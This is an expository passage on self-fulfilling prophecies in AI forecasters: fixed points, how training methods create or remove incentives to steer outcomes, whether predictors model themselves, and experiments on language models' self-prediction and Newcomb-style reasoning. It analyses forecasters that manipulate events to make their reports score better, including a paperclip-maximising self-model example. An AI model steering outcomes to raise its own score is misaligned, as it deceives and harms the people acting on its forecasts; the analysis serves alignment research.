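The problem of untested alternatives returns when the agent has to learn b from experience. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses about the bank, the true curve and a false one that moves any forecast halfway towards 90%. If the agent gives the false hypothesis a weight of just 20% and averages the two, the combined curve has only one fixed point, at 90%.

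The agent therefore forecasts 90%, and the chance of a run is 90%, as both hypotheses predict. It never gets evidence against the false hypothesis or discovers that it could have forecast 10%. It can't test this by forecasting 10% at random, because it thinks that forecast would be wrong and the first rule forbids it.

Demski thinks that an agent may at least learn attracting fixed points. If the newspaper forecasts 15%, the chance of a run is about 12.5%, so experience supports hypotheses that pull the forecast down towards 10%. But if it forecasts 65%, the chance is about 66%, which is evidence against any hypothesis that pulls the forecast back to 60%. So the agent may never learn a repelling fixed point, even if it would have been the best choice.

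He gives the example of a news network that honestly forecasts bank runs and finds that there are always about 5% more runs than it forecast. Each honest correction makes the next forecast worse for the banks. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but then they would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers might learn to add the 10% back.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, doesn't see why restricting the agent to attracting fixed points is so bad. In her example, an agent watches two devices, each with two positions. It controls one, and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it adopts an attracting belief about the device it controls, that device will take one position more often, while the other device will keep splitting evenly. The agent can then tell from the record which device it controls. If the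 device instead pushed the agent's beliefs away from both positions, there would be only one fixed point and nothing to choose. Her argument is a sketch, because a proof would need a version of FixDT for repeated decisions, which nobody had yet written out.

The second rule makes a FixDT agent choose between outcomes. A forecaster that follows only the first rule would give the same forecast whatever outcome it wanted. A FixDT agent that wants to protect savers will forecast 10%, and one that has bet on the bank's collapse will forecast 90%. Both forecasts are accurate and earn the same expected score, so you can't tell from the scores whether a forecaster has chosen the outcome.

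## Which training procedures lead to which kind of forecaster

The forecasters described so far already had a way of choosing their reports. A trained system acquires one during training, which repeatedly adjusts the system to improve its scores. If people act on its forecasts during training, the scores can improve because the forecasts become more accurate or because the events become more predictable. Some training procedures encourage both, and others encourage only accuracy.

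### Splitting the gradient

Many procedures change a system in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is the gradient of the score. To find out what it consists of, Oesterheld and colleagues start from a standard way of writing proper scoring rules:

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)ᵀ(q − p)

G(p) is the expected score of the report p when p is accurate. The function g is the gradient of G, so it measures how quickly the score of an accurate report rises as the report changes. Replacing q with f(p) and differentiating gives

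∇S(p, f(p)) = Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p)

Dg and Df are matrices containing the slopes of g and f. For a single event, with one probability to report, the formula is simpler:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

The first part is an accuracy term, which pushes the report towards the event's actual probability and is zero at a fixed point. The second is an influence term, which is the report's effect on the event multiplied by the value of making the event more predictable. It is zero if the report has no effect.

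In the version of the concert example where the forecaster publishes its figure beforehand and people buy tickets because of it, f(x) = 0.36 + 0.4x. With the quadratic score, G(x) = 2x² − 2x + 1 and g(x) = 4x − 2. The accuracy term is 4(f(x) − x), and the influence term is 0.4(4x − 2).

| Report | Chance of a sell-out | Accuracy term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
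| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 64% | −0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 68% | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% | 72% | −0.72 | 0.64 | −0.08 |

A procedure that follows only the accuracy term stops at the fixed point, 60%, while one that follows the sum stops at the best-scoring report, 80%.

The two end points coincide only in special cases. At a fixed point between 0 and 1, the accuracy term is zero, so the sum can be zero only if f is flat there or g is zero (as it is at 50% for the quadratic score). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if you draw f at random from a suitably broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point.

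### Updates that treat the outcome as fixed

In ordinary supervised learning, the forecaster gives a report, the event happens or doesn't, and the procedure calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on that same outcome. With the quadratic score, the gradient is 4(1 − x) if the concert sells out and −4x if it doesn't. At a report of 80%, the gradient is +0.8 with probability 68% and −3.2 with probability 32%, which averages to −0.48, the accuracy term in the table. At a report of 60%, the average is zero.

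The influence term is missing because the calculation leaves out the effect a different report would have had on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues write the objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where ⊥ is a stop-gradient, which leaves the value of f(p) unchanged but sets its slope to zero. No mathematical function can do both, but software for training neural networks provides the stop-gradient as an instruction. A developer who trains on observed outcomes doesn't need the instruction, because the outcome enters the calculation as a plain number.

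Stop-gradient training leaves out influence of every kind, causal or not, so it doesn't produce a causal forecaster, which would count the effect of its published figure on sales and report 80%. The trained system is still more accurate than the consequence-blind forecaster that reported 56%, because the outcomes in the training data already reflect the effect of the reports.

The choice of scoring rule also matters less under stop-gradient training. All smooth, strictly proper rules for which g always has a positive slope have the same resting points, because their accuracy term is zero only where f(p) = p. The best-scoring report does depend on the rule. In the concert example, it is about 73% under the logarithmic score, not 80%.

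Several variants of the procedure have the same end points. The developer can average the gradient over a batch of outcomes, or train the current report on the average of all past outcomes, as in Stuart Armstrong's 2018 proposal for a "backwards-facing oracle". Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a few smoothness conditions, if a version of this oracle converges to a report strictly between 0 and 1, that report is a fixed point.

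These results describe what training encourages on the training questions. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that training might not converge and that a system might pursue a different objective on new questions.

### Retraining on the latest outcomes

A developer can also change the report all at once. In repeated risk minimisation, which Perdomo and colleagues studied in 2020, the developer publishes a report, finds the report that would have scored best on the resulting outcomes, publishes that one, and repeats. With a strictly proper scoring rule and enough data, the report after p is f(p). The same repeated correction took the bank forecaster from 50% down to 10%.

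The process reaches a fixed point from any starting point if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. In the concert example, the constant is 0.4, so each round removes 60% of the remaining distance. Even if f is steeper in places, the process converges when it starts close enough to a fixed point where the slope is between −1 and 1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point and 0.64 at 90%, but about 1.2 at 60%, so forecasters drift away from 60%. With more than two outcomes, the process converges from nearby if every eigenvalue of Df at the fixed point has an absolute value below 1.

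A forecaster that corrects itself in small steps can settle at a fixed point that it would overshoot with full corrections. Suppose that near a fixed point of 50%, each extra percentage point in the report lowers the event's probability by 1.5 points. A forecaster that starts at 52% and corrects itself fully moves to 47%, then to 54.5%, and keeps swinging further from 50%. If it moves only a tenth of the way each round, it goes from 52% to 51.5%, then to about 51.1%, and eventually settles at 50%. Small steps don't help with the bank's 60% fixed point, because every correction near it moves the forecast further away.

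### A learner that doesn't know it has influence

Vanessa Kosoy has described a learner that reaches a fixed point even though it assumes its predictions affect nothing. In each round, it predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The learner assumes that A has the same probability in every round and uses Bayesian updating to estimate it. It then samples its prediction from its beliefs, so if it assigns A a 30% probability, it has a 30% chance of predicting A.

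Sampling makes sense for a system that predicts something as complex as a speech, though it seems odd for a question with two answers. There are far too many possible speeches to list with their probabilities, and the single most likely one may be very unlike a typical speech.

If the learner says A in a proportion p of rounds, A happens in a proportion 0.99p. The learner's estimate can match its record in the long run only if p is zero, so it ends up almost always saying B, the perfectly self-fulfilling answer.

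A small change to the example shows that the learner settles at a fixed point and doesn't maximize its score, so its behavior isn't a preference for predictable outcomes. Suppose that B happens only 98% of the time when the learner says B. The proportion of rounds with A is then 0.99p + 0.02(1 − p), which equals p when p is two-thirds. The learner settles there and is right about 98.7% of the time, although it would be right 99% of the time if it always said A.

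The drift in Kosoy's original example is also extremely slow. The learner gives every past round equal weight, so each new round changes its estimate less than the one before. For its expected estimate of A to fall by half, the amount of data has to double about a hundred times. A learner that moved its estimate 1% of the way towards each new outcome would need only about 7,000 rounds for the same fall. You can therefore infer little from the end point about what a system will do during a realistic period of training.

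### What counts as regret

Some learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret, the difference between the learner's total score and a benchmark's. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero. For a forecaster that influences events, the guarantee depends on the choice of benchmark.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who knows f(p), the probability of each event given the forecaster's report p, but doesn't know the outcome. The expert's best report is f(p), and both are scored on the outcome that followed the forecaster's report. Regret is how much better the expert scores. With the quadratic score, the expected regret in each round is the penalty for inaccuracy, 2(p − f(p))². They prove that, as long as the functions involved are continuous and the scores don't vary too wildly, average regret falls to zero exactly when the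 average prediction error does. This can happen even if the forecaster keeps moving between fixed points instead of settling on one report.

Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) use a benchmark scored on the outcomes its own report would have produced. Regret then falls to zero only if the forecaster's reports approach the best-scoring report. The table shows average regret in the concert example for a forecaster that always gives the same report.

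| Report | Regret against an accurate report on the same outcomes | Regret against the best report with its own outcomes | Regret against perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.016 | 0.480 |
| 80% | 0.029 | 0 | 0.464 |

The last column uses a benchmark that always reports the actual outcome with certainty. No forecaster can match it when outcomes are uncertain. Because the benchmark scores exactly 1 in every round, a forecaster can reduce its regret only by raising its own score, which gives it a reason to steer. So whether a "no regret" forecaster will be accurate or will steer depends on the benchmark used to measure its regret.

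### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the system tries different reports, and the procedure makes the ones that scored well more likely. Suppose its reports vary between 55% and 65%. When it publishes 65%, the concert has a 62% chance of selling out and the average score is 0.527. When it publishes 55%, the chance is 58% and the average score is 0.511. If the chance had been 60% both times, the two reports would have scored the same. The procedure compares the scores that followed each report, so it includes the influence term and raises the reports until they reach 80%.

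A policy-gradient method does this by changing the probability π(x) of each report in proportion to the average of

S(x, y) ∇log π(x)

where y is the outcome that followed report x. Another method is to learn a Q-function, which is an estimate of the average score for each possible report. If the system tries reports at random, the estimates approach S(x, f(x)), and the report with the highest estimate is 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that both methods favour the best-scoring report. They contrast them with supervised updates, which differentiate the score of an outcome that has already happened.

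A system trained in this way gives the same report as the evidential forecaster, but it may never compare reports as an evidential decision theorist would. The comparison already happened during training, so the finished system might simply have learned to say 80% about concerts like this one.

The influence term shrinks when many forecasters share the influence. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a prediction market in which each trader submits one report and the event responds to a weighted average of them. In the concert example, suppose the traders have equal weights and each gives its best report given the others' reports. A single trader reports 80%, two each report 65%, and ten each report about 60.7%. With ten traders, each still gets the full benefit of being accurate but has only a tenth of the influence.

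### When the event responds to a habit

The Q-function leads the forecaster to report 80% if ticket buyers respond to the report it actually gives. In the earlier example, a promoter had already advertised the forecaster's usual figure, so the forecaster's random reports came too late to affect sales, and its record led it to report 60%.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It covers environments where rewards can depend on the learner's policy (the probability with which it takes each action) as well as on the action it takes. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. On those days, other drivers treat it normally and it has fewer accidents. But if people know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer.

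Their learners are value-based. They estimate the expected reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that such a learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and its random exploration dies away. The policy it converges to must then be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that policy.

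In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 with a probability equal to the learner's own probability of one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes pays 5 more, whether or not the 10 is there. A learner that always takes one box therefore gets 10 each time, while one that always takes both gets 5. But under any policy, the learner's estimate of the payoff ends up 5 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one. Always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only one the learner can converge to.

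This holds only if the learner keeps exploring, because otherwise it may never get an accurate estimate for an action it has stopped taking. Bell and colleagues show that without exploration, the policy the learner converges to has to satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing. A forecaster could likewise keep forecasting 80% if it never tried another forecast.

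If rewards vary continuously with the policy, there is always a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not find it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, apart from rare experiments, can't do this, so it never settles. The forecaster that had to say whether a patient got worse would likewise keep switching between yes and no if the hospital adapted its care to the forecaster's usual answer. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of Death in Damascus with a lower penalty for meeting Death in Aleppo, where the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that chose more randomly, and reduced the randomness slowly enough, reliably reached this policy. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even these learners can't converge.

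### Repeating what has worked

These results seem to conflict with *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018), which shows that a learner that repeats what has worked well follows EDT. The learner's average reward in the cases where it took an action estimates the expected reward given that action, which is the quantity EDT maximises. If Newcomb's predictor reliably foresees each choice, one-boxing will therefore have earned more on average than two-boxing.

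MacDermott and colleagues also point out that EDT and CDT need different data. You can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by watching similar agents choose and recording what happens to them. To estimate the ones CDT needs, you would have to assign the agents' choices at random, in a way that Newcomb's predictor couldn't foresee.

Bell and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to a difference in what the learners assign values to. The learner in the earlier work assigns a value to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy, while theirs chooses a policy but assigns values to single actions. They add that if the predictor foresees each action, including the random ones, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which the learner can observe that one-boxing pays more. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier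 and Shen (2016) put unmodified reinforcement learners into versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners chose the actions with the highest expected utility, which is consistent with the evidential result.

For the concert forecaster, the results fit together like this:

| What ticket sales respond to | How the forecaster learns | Where it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The report it gives each time | It values each report by the scores that followed | 80% |
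| Its usual report | It values each report by the scores that followed, and keeps exploring | 60% |
| Its usual report | It values each habit by the scores it earned under that habit | 80% |
| Either | Supervised updates treat the outcome as fixed | 60% |

An ordinary policy-gradient method also compares reports drawn from a single policy, so its updates should omit the effect of the policy itself, and it should stop at 60% in the second case. But Bell and colleagues analyse only value-based learners and leave policy gradients for later work.

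They mention that one way around the problem is to learn an estimate of each policy's expected reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It builds an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans around the lowest expected reward consistent with its uncertainty about the environment. A method that values whole policies would earn a forecaster a higher score, but it would do so by bringing back the incentive to steer.

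### When a judge assigns the reward

A forecaster's reward may also come from a judge who never learns the outcome. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that try to maximise the reward an overseer gives them. The overseer bases the reward on how much value it expects the agent to have achieved. The agent uses one decision theory to choose an action, and the overseer may use another to evaluate it.

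He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In the first, the overseer sees how much money the agent got and bases the reward on that, so the agent's own decision theory determines whether it takes one box or two. In the second, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses EDT will value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, while one who uses CDT will always value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing. The agent's choice now causes the reward directly, so an EDT agent and a CDT agent will both do whatever the overseer's theory recommends.

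An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that after the agent has taken both boxes, the best estimate of the value it achieved is $101,000. But if she bases rewards on her best estimates, she will teach the agent to take one box. To teach it to take both, as CDT recommends, she has to give rewards that she considers inaccurate.

Most forecasters resemble the agent whose overseer sees the money, because their scores depend on what happened. But suppose a judge never finds out whether the concert sold out and has to grade the report by estimating its score. If she treats the report as evidence of what the promoter advertised, she will use f(x) and give the highest grade to a report of 80%. If she thinks the concert had a 60% chance of selling out whatever the forecaster says now, she will give the highest grade to a report of 60%. Evidential and causal forecasters will both give her the report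 she grades highest.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices must have the overseer assign rewards before it learns anything new about the world. This makes the rewards less accurate, which may slow learning. His proofs assume that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT, so they don't show which theory an agent would learn.

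### Training language models to forecast

A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast. The model reasons in writing and states a probability, and its reward is a proper score based on the outcome. If the questions are about events that happened before training, the reports can't affect them. The influence term is then zero, and reinforcement learning encourages the same reports as supervised learning. The same is true of future events if nobody outside the training process sees or anticipates the reports.

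If the developer publishes forecasts during training, the details of the training method affect which kind of forecaster results. A common approach is to sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. But a real event happens only once, so every answer in the group gets its score from the same outcome.

Suppose the model samples reports of 55% and 65% about a concert, and the developer publishes one of them at random.

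| Published report | Chance of a sell-out | Expected score of the 55% report | Expected score of the 65% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| 65% | 62% | 0.519 | 0.527 |
| Average | 60% | 0.515 | 0.515 |

Publishing 65% makes the concert more predictable, but this raises both scores. Neither report scores higher on average, so the model has no incentive to move away from 60%. Comparing answers within a group has the effect of a stop-gradient here, even though the method is reinforcement learning. The incentive to steer would return if each answer had its own outcome, for instance in a simulated market that the developer could rerun for every sampled report.

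The incentive may also be too weak to matter. If each percentage point in the report changed the chance of a sell-out by only a hundredth of a point, and the fixed point were still 60%, the best-scoring report would be about 60.1% and would raise the average score by roughly two millionths. The score for a single report near 60% varies by 0.4 depending on whether the concert sells out, so such a small advantage would be very hard to detect in training.

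If forecasts had a larger influence on outcomes, developers could unintentionally bring back the incentive to steer them. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a search over training methods can bypass a stop-gradient if it picks the method with the highest total score. The same would happen if a developer had several finished models publish forecasts, each about its own set of concerts, and kept the one with the best record. A model that reported 80% would have a better average score than one that reported 60%, so the developer would keep the model that steers outcomes, even if every update during its training had treated them as fixed.

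## What a predictor trained only on past data would do

A developer can keep these incentives out of training by using only events that were over before the forecaster existed. But this kind of training doesn't determine what the forecaster will do after its release, when people may act on its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the data include no case in which the model's own prediction influenced the outcome, so training never rewards the model for taking its influence into account. They add that training never rewards it for ignoring its influence either, because the data include no case in which the prediction should have influenced the outcome but didn't.

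### Five rules that fit the same data

Between them, Hubinger and colleagues and Rubi and Johannes discuss versions of five rules that a forecaster might learn:

1. Report the chance of the event if nobody publishes a forecast.
2. Average the chances that would follow from the various reports it might give.
3. Start with a guess, work out the chance that would follow from publishing it, treat that as the new guess, and stop after a few rounds.
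4. Find a fixed point.
5. Find the report with the highest expected score.

For a past event with probability q, the response function is flat, so the fixed point and the best-scoring report are both q. The other three rules also give q, because the event's probability is the same with any forecast or none. These rules therefore all give the same training loss, so training cannot select between them on accuracy alone.

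The rules give different forecasts when the forecaster publishes its figure before a concert. Suppose such concerts sell out half the time when nobody publishes a forecast, and with probability f(x) = 0.36 + 0.4x when the forecaster publishes x.

| How the forecaster arrives at its report | Report | Chance of a sell-out after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that nobody publishes a forecast | 50% | 56% |
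| Averages over the reports it might give (50% on average) | 56% | 58.4% |
| Starts from 50% and stops after three rounds | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Finds the fixed point | 60% | 60% |
| Maximises the expected quadratic score | 80% | 68% |

The first four reports are fairly close together because the curve is gentle. In the bank example, the starting guess matters much more. After three rounds, a forecaster that starts from 50% reports a 41% chance of a run, while one that starts from 70% reports 76%. Hubinger and colleagues worry about cutting the process short because it is unclear how a model would choose its starting assumptions, though they don't think doing so is necessarily dangerous.

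A forecaster could also cut the process short by accident. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that simulates itself, including the simulated version's simulation of itself, and so on. If the predictor underestimates its computing power, the innermost copy may crash first. The next copy out then predicts how the world will respond to a crashed predictor, the copy outside that one predicts how the world will respond to that prediction, and each further copy does the same.

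Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honest reports rather than score-seeking ones. Honest and score-seeking forecasters both have to estimate the probability of the event, but the score-seeker then has to calculate what to report. This extra step never improves the score on past events, so simpler training solutions would leave it out. We therefore have some reason to doubt that the concert forecaster will report 80%. But the argument doesn't help us choose among the other four reports, because each comes from a forecaster that honestly reports its estimate, and these forecasters differ only in how they make that estimate.

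Training on past data also doesn't determine whether a forecaster aims for its report to be as accurate as possible when it gives it, or to have been accurate once the outcome is known. Only a forecaster with the second aim has a reason to make an old forecast come true if it later gets the chance. The training data contain no such chances, so both kinds do equally well on them. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will lead to a causal forecaster by default, but point out that a smart acausal one would give the same answers on the training data.

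A language model's training data include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts. A model that learns to predict what a central banker will write has to learn that she chooses her words with the markets in mind. Hubinger and colleagues think that a model might reason this way about its own predictions. To do so, it would have to identify the forecaster it is reasoning about as the system giving the answer.

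### Would a predictor recognise itself?

In 2019, readers of Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic debated whether a predictor would make this connection. John_Maxwell thought a learning algorithm would treat data about itself like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a box called the Predict-O-Matic whose predictions are usually right, but it would not treat that box as special. People have brains but aren't born expert neuroscientists, and he thought a predictor would likewise have to learn about itself by observation.

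Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models. If the data contain enough about the predictor, it has to form some model of itself. Keeping that model separate from the machinery that makes its predictions would mean storing the same information twice. A simpler network would use the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself.

Maxwell objected that the training data usually aren't about the model, so there is nothing to store twice. A file-compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that the model's simplicity matters, not the data's. Training has to produce the prediction method in a network like GPT-2, an early language model, because nobody writes it by hand. The network therefore already contains that information and doesn't need to learn it again.

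Maxwell then drew a distinction between using the same machinery as another system and recognising that system as oneself. You might expect every stapler in an office to work the same way without thinking they are all one stapler. This distinction seems right, and Hubinger's argument doesn't remove it. A predictor could use its own machinery to work out what the newspaper's AI system will say about the bank, without realising that it is that system.

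But a predictor that did this would face a regress, because to work out the newspaper's forecast, it would first have to predict that same forecast. Maxwell suggested that some part of the system might detect the wasted computation and switch to a cruder model, such as "this machine's predictions usually come true".

Maxwell later realised that this crude model could itself lead to a fixed point. Suppose the predictor drafts an account of the coming week in which the newspaper forecasts a 50% chance of a run. The actual chance would then be 47.6%, which conflicts with the belief that the newspaper is accurate. The predictor changes the newspaper's forecast to match, which changes the chance again, and repeats this until the two agree at 10%. The same thing could happen if the newspaper used another company's system, so the predictor doesn't need to recognise itself. Maxwell conceded that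 the process might not always work, since each change can create a new inconsistency. He still thought that a good search would tend to find a fixed point, because it would be among the most plausible stories.

One commenter gave an example in which a crude self-model makes itself true. A predictor models the box on your desk as making self-fulfilling prophecies that maximise the number of paperclips. You ask the box how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The answer affects how well you protect them, and if they seem unsafe, you will keep more records on paper and need more paperclips. The predictor therefore gives the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The forecast is accurate, so it provides no evidence against the self-model that produced it.

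Lukas Finnveden argued that whether the predictor would look for fixed points depends on how the developer gathers the outcomes it trains on. If the developer collects all the situations and outcomes beforehand, the predictor can't affect the data, and Finnveden agreed with Maxwell that it probably wouldn't look for fixed points. If the predictor instead forecasts real events and the developer trains it on what happens next, Finnveden expected training to favour a predictor that finds fixed points. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that a developer might do it while believing it was ordinary supervised learning. The analysis of stop-gradients showed that even ordinary supervised updates can lead to fixed points when the reports affect the outcomes.

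Demski thought there was no sharp distinction between finding a fixed point by chance and searching for one. Suppose someone often asks a predictor what they will do, and often does what it predicts. The predictor learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. Together they unintentionally optimise for self-fulfilling predictions. A predictor that anticipates this process can skip to its result. In the concert example, it would report 60% immediately instead of approaching that figure over many rounds. Demski added that this anticipation is less reliable than a formal search.

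Maxwell's starting assumption fits present language models less well than it fitted the systems of 2019. The training data of present models include much writing about language models, as well as text produced by their predecessors. Hubinger and colleagues note that data influenced by a close predecessor can contain something similar to self-reference. Developers also often tell a model which model it is, so it doesn't have to infer this.

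Finnveden's distinction still holds, because it depends on the training procedure and not on the model's abilities. Demski's argument has become more relevant, since many models now reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can adjust its forecast for how readers will react to it, which requires only ordinary reasoning about the world. Hubinger's argument is about what happens inside the network, and self-prediction experiments provide some evidence about that.

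### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models can correctly report facts about themselves that they couldn't have learned from their training data. In one task, a model continued the sentence "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate session, the researchers asked the model what the second character of its answer would be. The correct reply was "i", and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

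Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On sets of tasks left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model might improve in this way just by learning patterns that any observer could learn. To check, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B's answers, on as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Although GPT-4o was generally more capable, Llama's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers. Its predictions about itself followed its new behaviour, even though this training included no questions about how it would behave.

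The researchers suggest that the model may simulate itself by working out what it would answer and then reading off the second character. This would be the kind of shared machinery Hubinger expected. But the ability was weak until the models had trained on thousands of examples of their own behaviour, which fits Maxwell's view that self-knowledge requires data.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions the comparison between models. One model may predict itself better because the two models have different training data or tend to learn different patterns, rather than because it can introspect. This objection applies less to the experiment in which the model's own behaviour changed, because that experiment doesn't depend on comparing two models.

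Some more recent research examines whether models can detect changes to their internal states. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that language models recognise noise applied to their activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who describe the introspection that emerges in AI as "content-agnostic". The ability to notice a disturbance would help a forecaster much less than the ability to predict an answer.

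Even the ability to predict answers has limited bearing on forecasts. Binder and colleagues found that their models struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, and that the training didn't help them coordinate with copies of themselves. The questions were also simpler than the concert forecast in one respect, because the continuation "Kingdom of Nejd" doesn't depend on what the model predicts about its second character, whereas the forecaster's report may depend on its prediction of that report.

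A forecaster can, however, find a fixed point without predicting itself. If it knows how ticket buyers respond, it only has to solve x = 0.36 + 0.4x. A model may therefore account for its influence even if it predicts itself poorly. We also can't conclude that a model compares the scores of different reports just because it predicts itself well.

### What models answer about Newcomb's problem

Another way to study a model's decision theory is to ask it about Newcomb-like problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and another group of co-authors built a dataset of such questions. Some have answers that all decision theorists accept, while the "attitude" questions are ones they disagree about. More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations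 of Claude Opus 4.7.

Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer. Leaving aside a group of confounded questions, there were 17:

- In 13, EDT agrees with two related theories. One is an updateless version of EDT, which chooses a policy without first updating on what it has observed. The other is functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running.
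- In two, ordinary EDT disagrees with both of these theories.
- One mentions EDT by name, which makes EDT and functional decision theory give different answers.
- One is unclear.

One of the 13 is a version of the smoking lesion. The tickle defence implies that an evidential decision theorist who knows her own urges would smoke, but Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking. An evidential reasoner who doesn't use the defence would make the same choice, so a model can lose points on the EDT scale without reasoning causally.

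The confounded questions account for another 16 answers that partly depart from EDT. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Opus said all four times that the assistant has no duty to warn her, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who thinks EDT is correct could also see no duty to warn her. Cooper says these questions probably make Opus's EDT score artificially low.

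### How models treat similar players

Kundu and colleagues tested how models act as well as what they say about decision theory. They had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. CDT recommends defecting at every level of similarity, because a player's choice doesn't affect the other's. EDT recommends cooperating if the similarity makes the other player sufficiently likely to choose the same action.

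When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. The researchers collected ten answers for each setting, so the cooperation rates are rough.

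Another model, used as a judge, found that the models' written reasoning usually aimed to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total payoff, which suggests that they weren't simply being generous. As the similarity score rose, their reasoning more often included the argument that similar players will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even when the similarity score was 100%, as a causal decision theorist would.

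Other results are harder to explain as careful evidential reasoning. Cooperation hardly depended on which test the researchers used to calculate the similarity score, and the Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that were random noise. EDT gives no reason to respond to a score known to be noise. Some models also cooperated less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities.

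Kundu and colleagues also formalize this reasoning. A strategy is stable for a player if no other strategy looks better, assuming that when this player switches, the other player switches too with probability b. When b is zero, the stable strategies are ordinary Nash equilibria. When b is one, they are the strategies that work best if everyone adopts them.

The same idea can be applied to the concert. Suppose the advertised figure came from a similar forecaster, and that the ticket sales are already over. Each forecaster expects the other to report x. If one considers reporting y instead, it thinks there is a probability b that the other made the same change, so x is stable if no y has a higher value of

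S(y, 0.36 + 0.4(by + (1 − b)x))

With the quadratic score, the stable report is

x = (1.44 − 0.8b) / (2.4 − 1.6b)

| Probability that the other forecaster made the same change | Stable report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

The forecaster moves gradually from the causal report to the evidential one. Researchers could look for this shift in a model's forecasts by telling the model how similar it is to the forecaster whose figure the promoter advertised, and seeing whether its report moves away from 60% as the similarity increases.

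### Why advice is weak evidence about forecasts

A chat model that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem isn't necessarily an evidential forecaster. It may have learned the recommendation from philosophers' writing or from another model's answers. When it forecasts whether a concert will sell out, it may simply estimate the chance without calculating how its score would change if it reported a different number, in which case its recommendation about boxes doesn't affect the forecast.

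A model that recommends taking both boxes could also make evidential predictions. A causal decision theorist would predict that someone who takes both boxes will probably find $1,000. She uses the correlation between choices and payouts when she predicts, though she rejects it as a reason for choosing one box.

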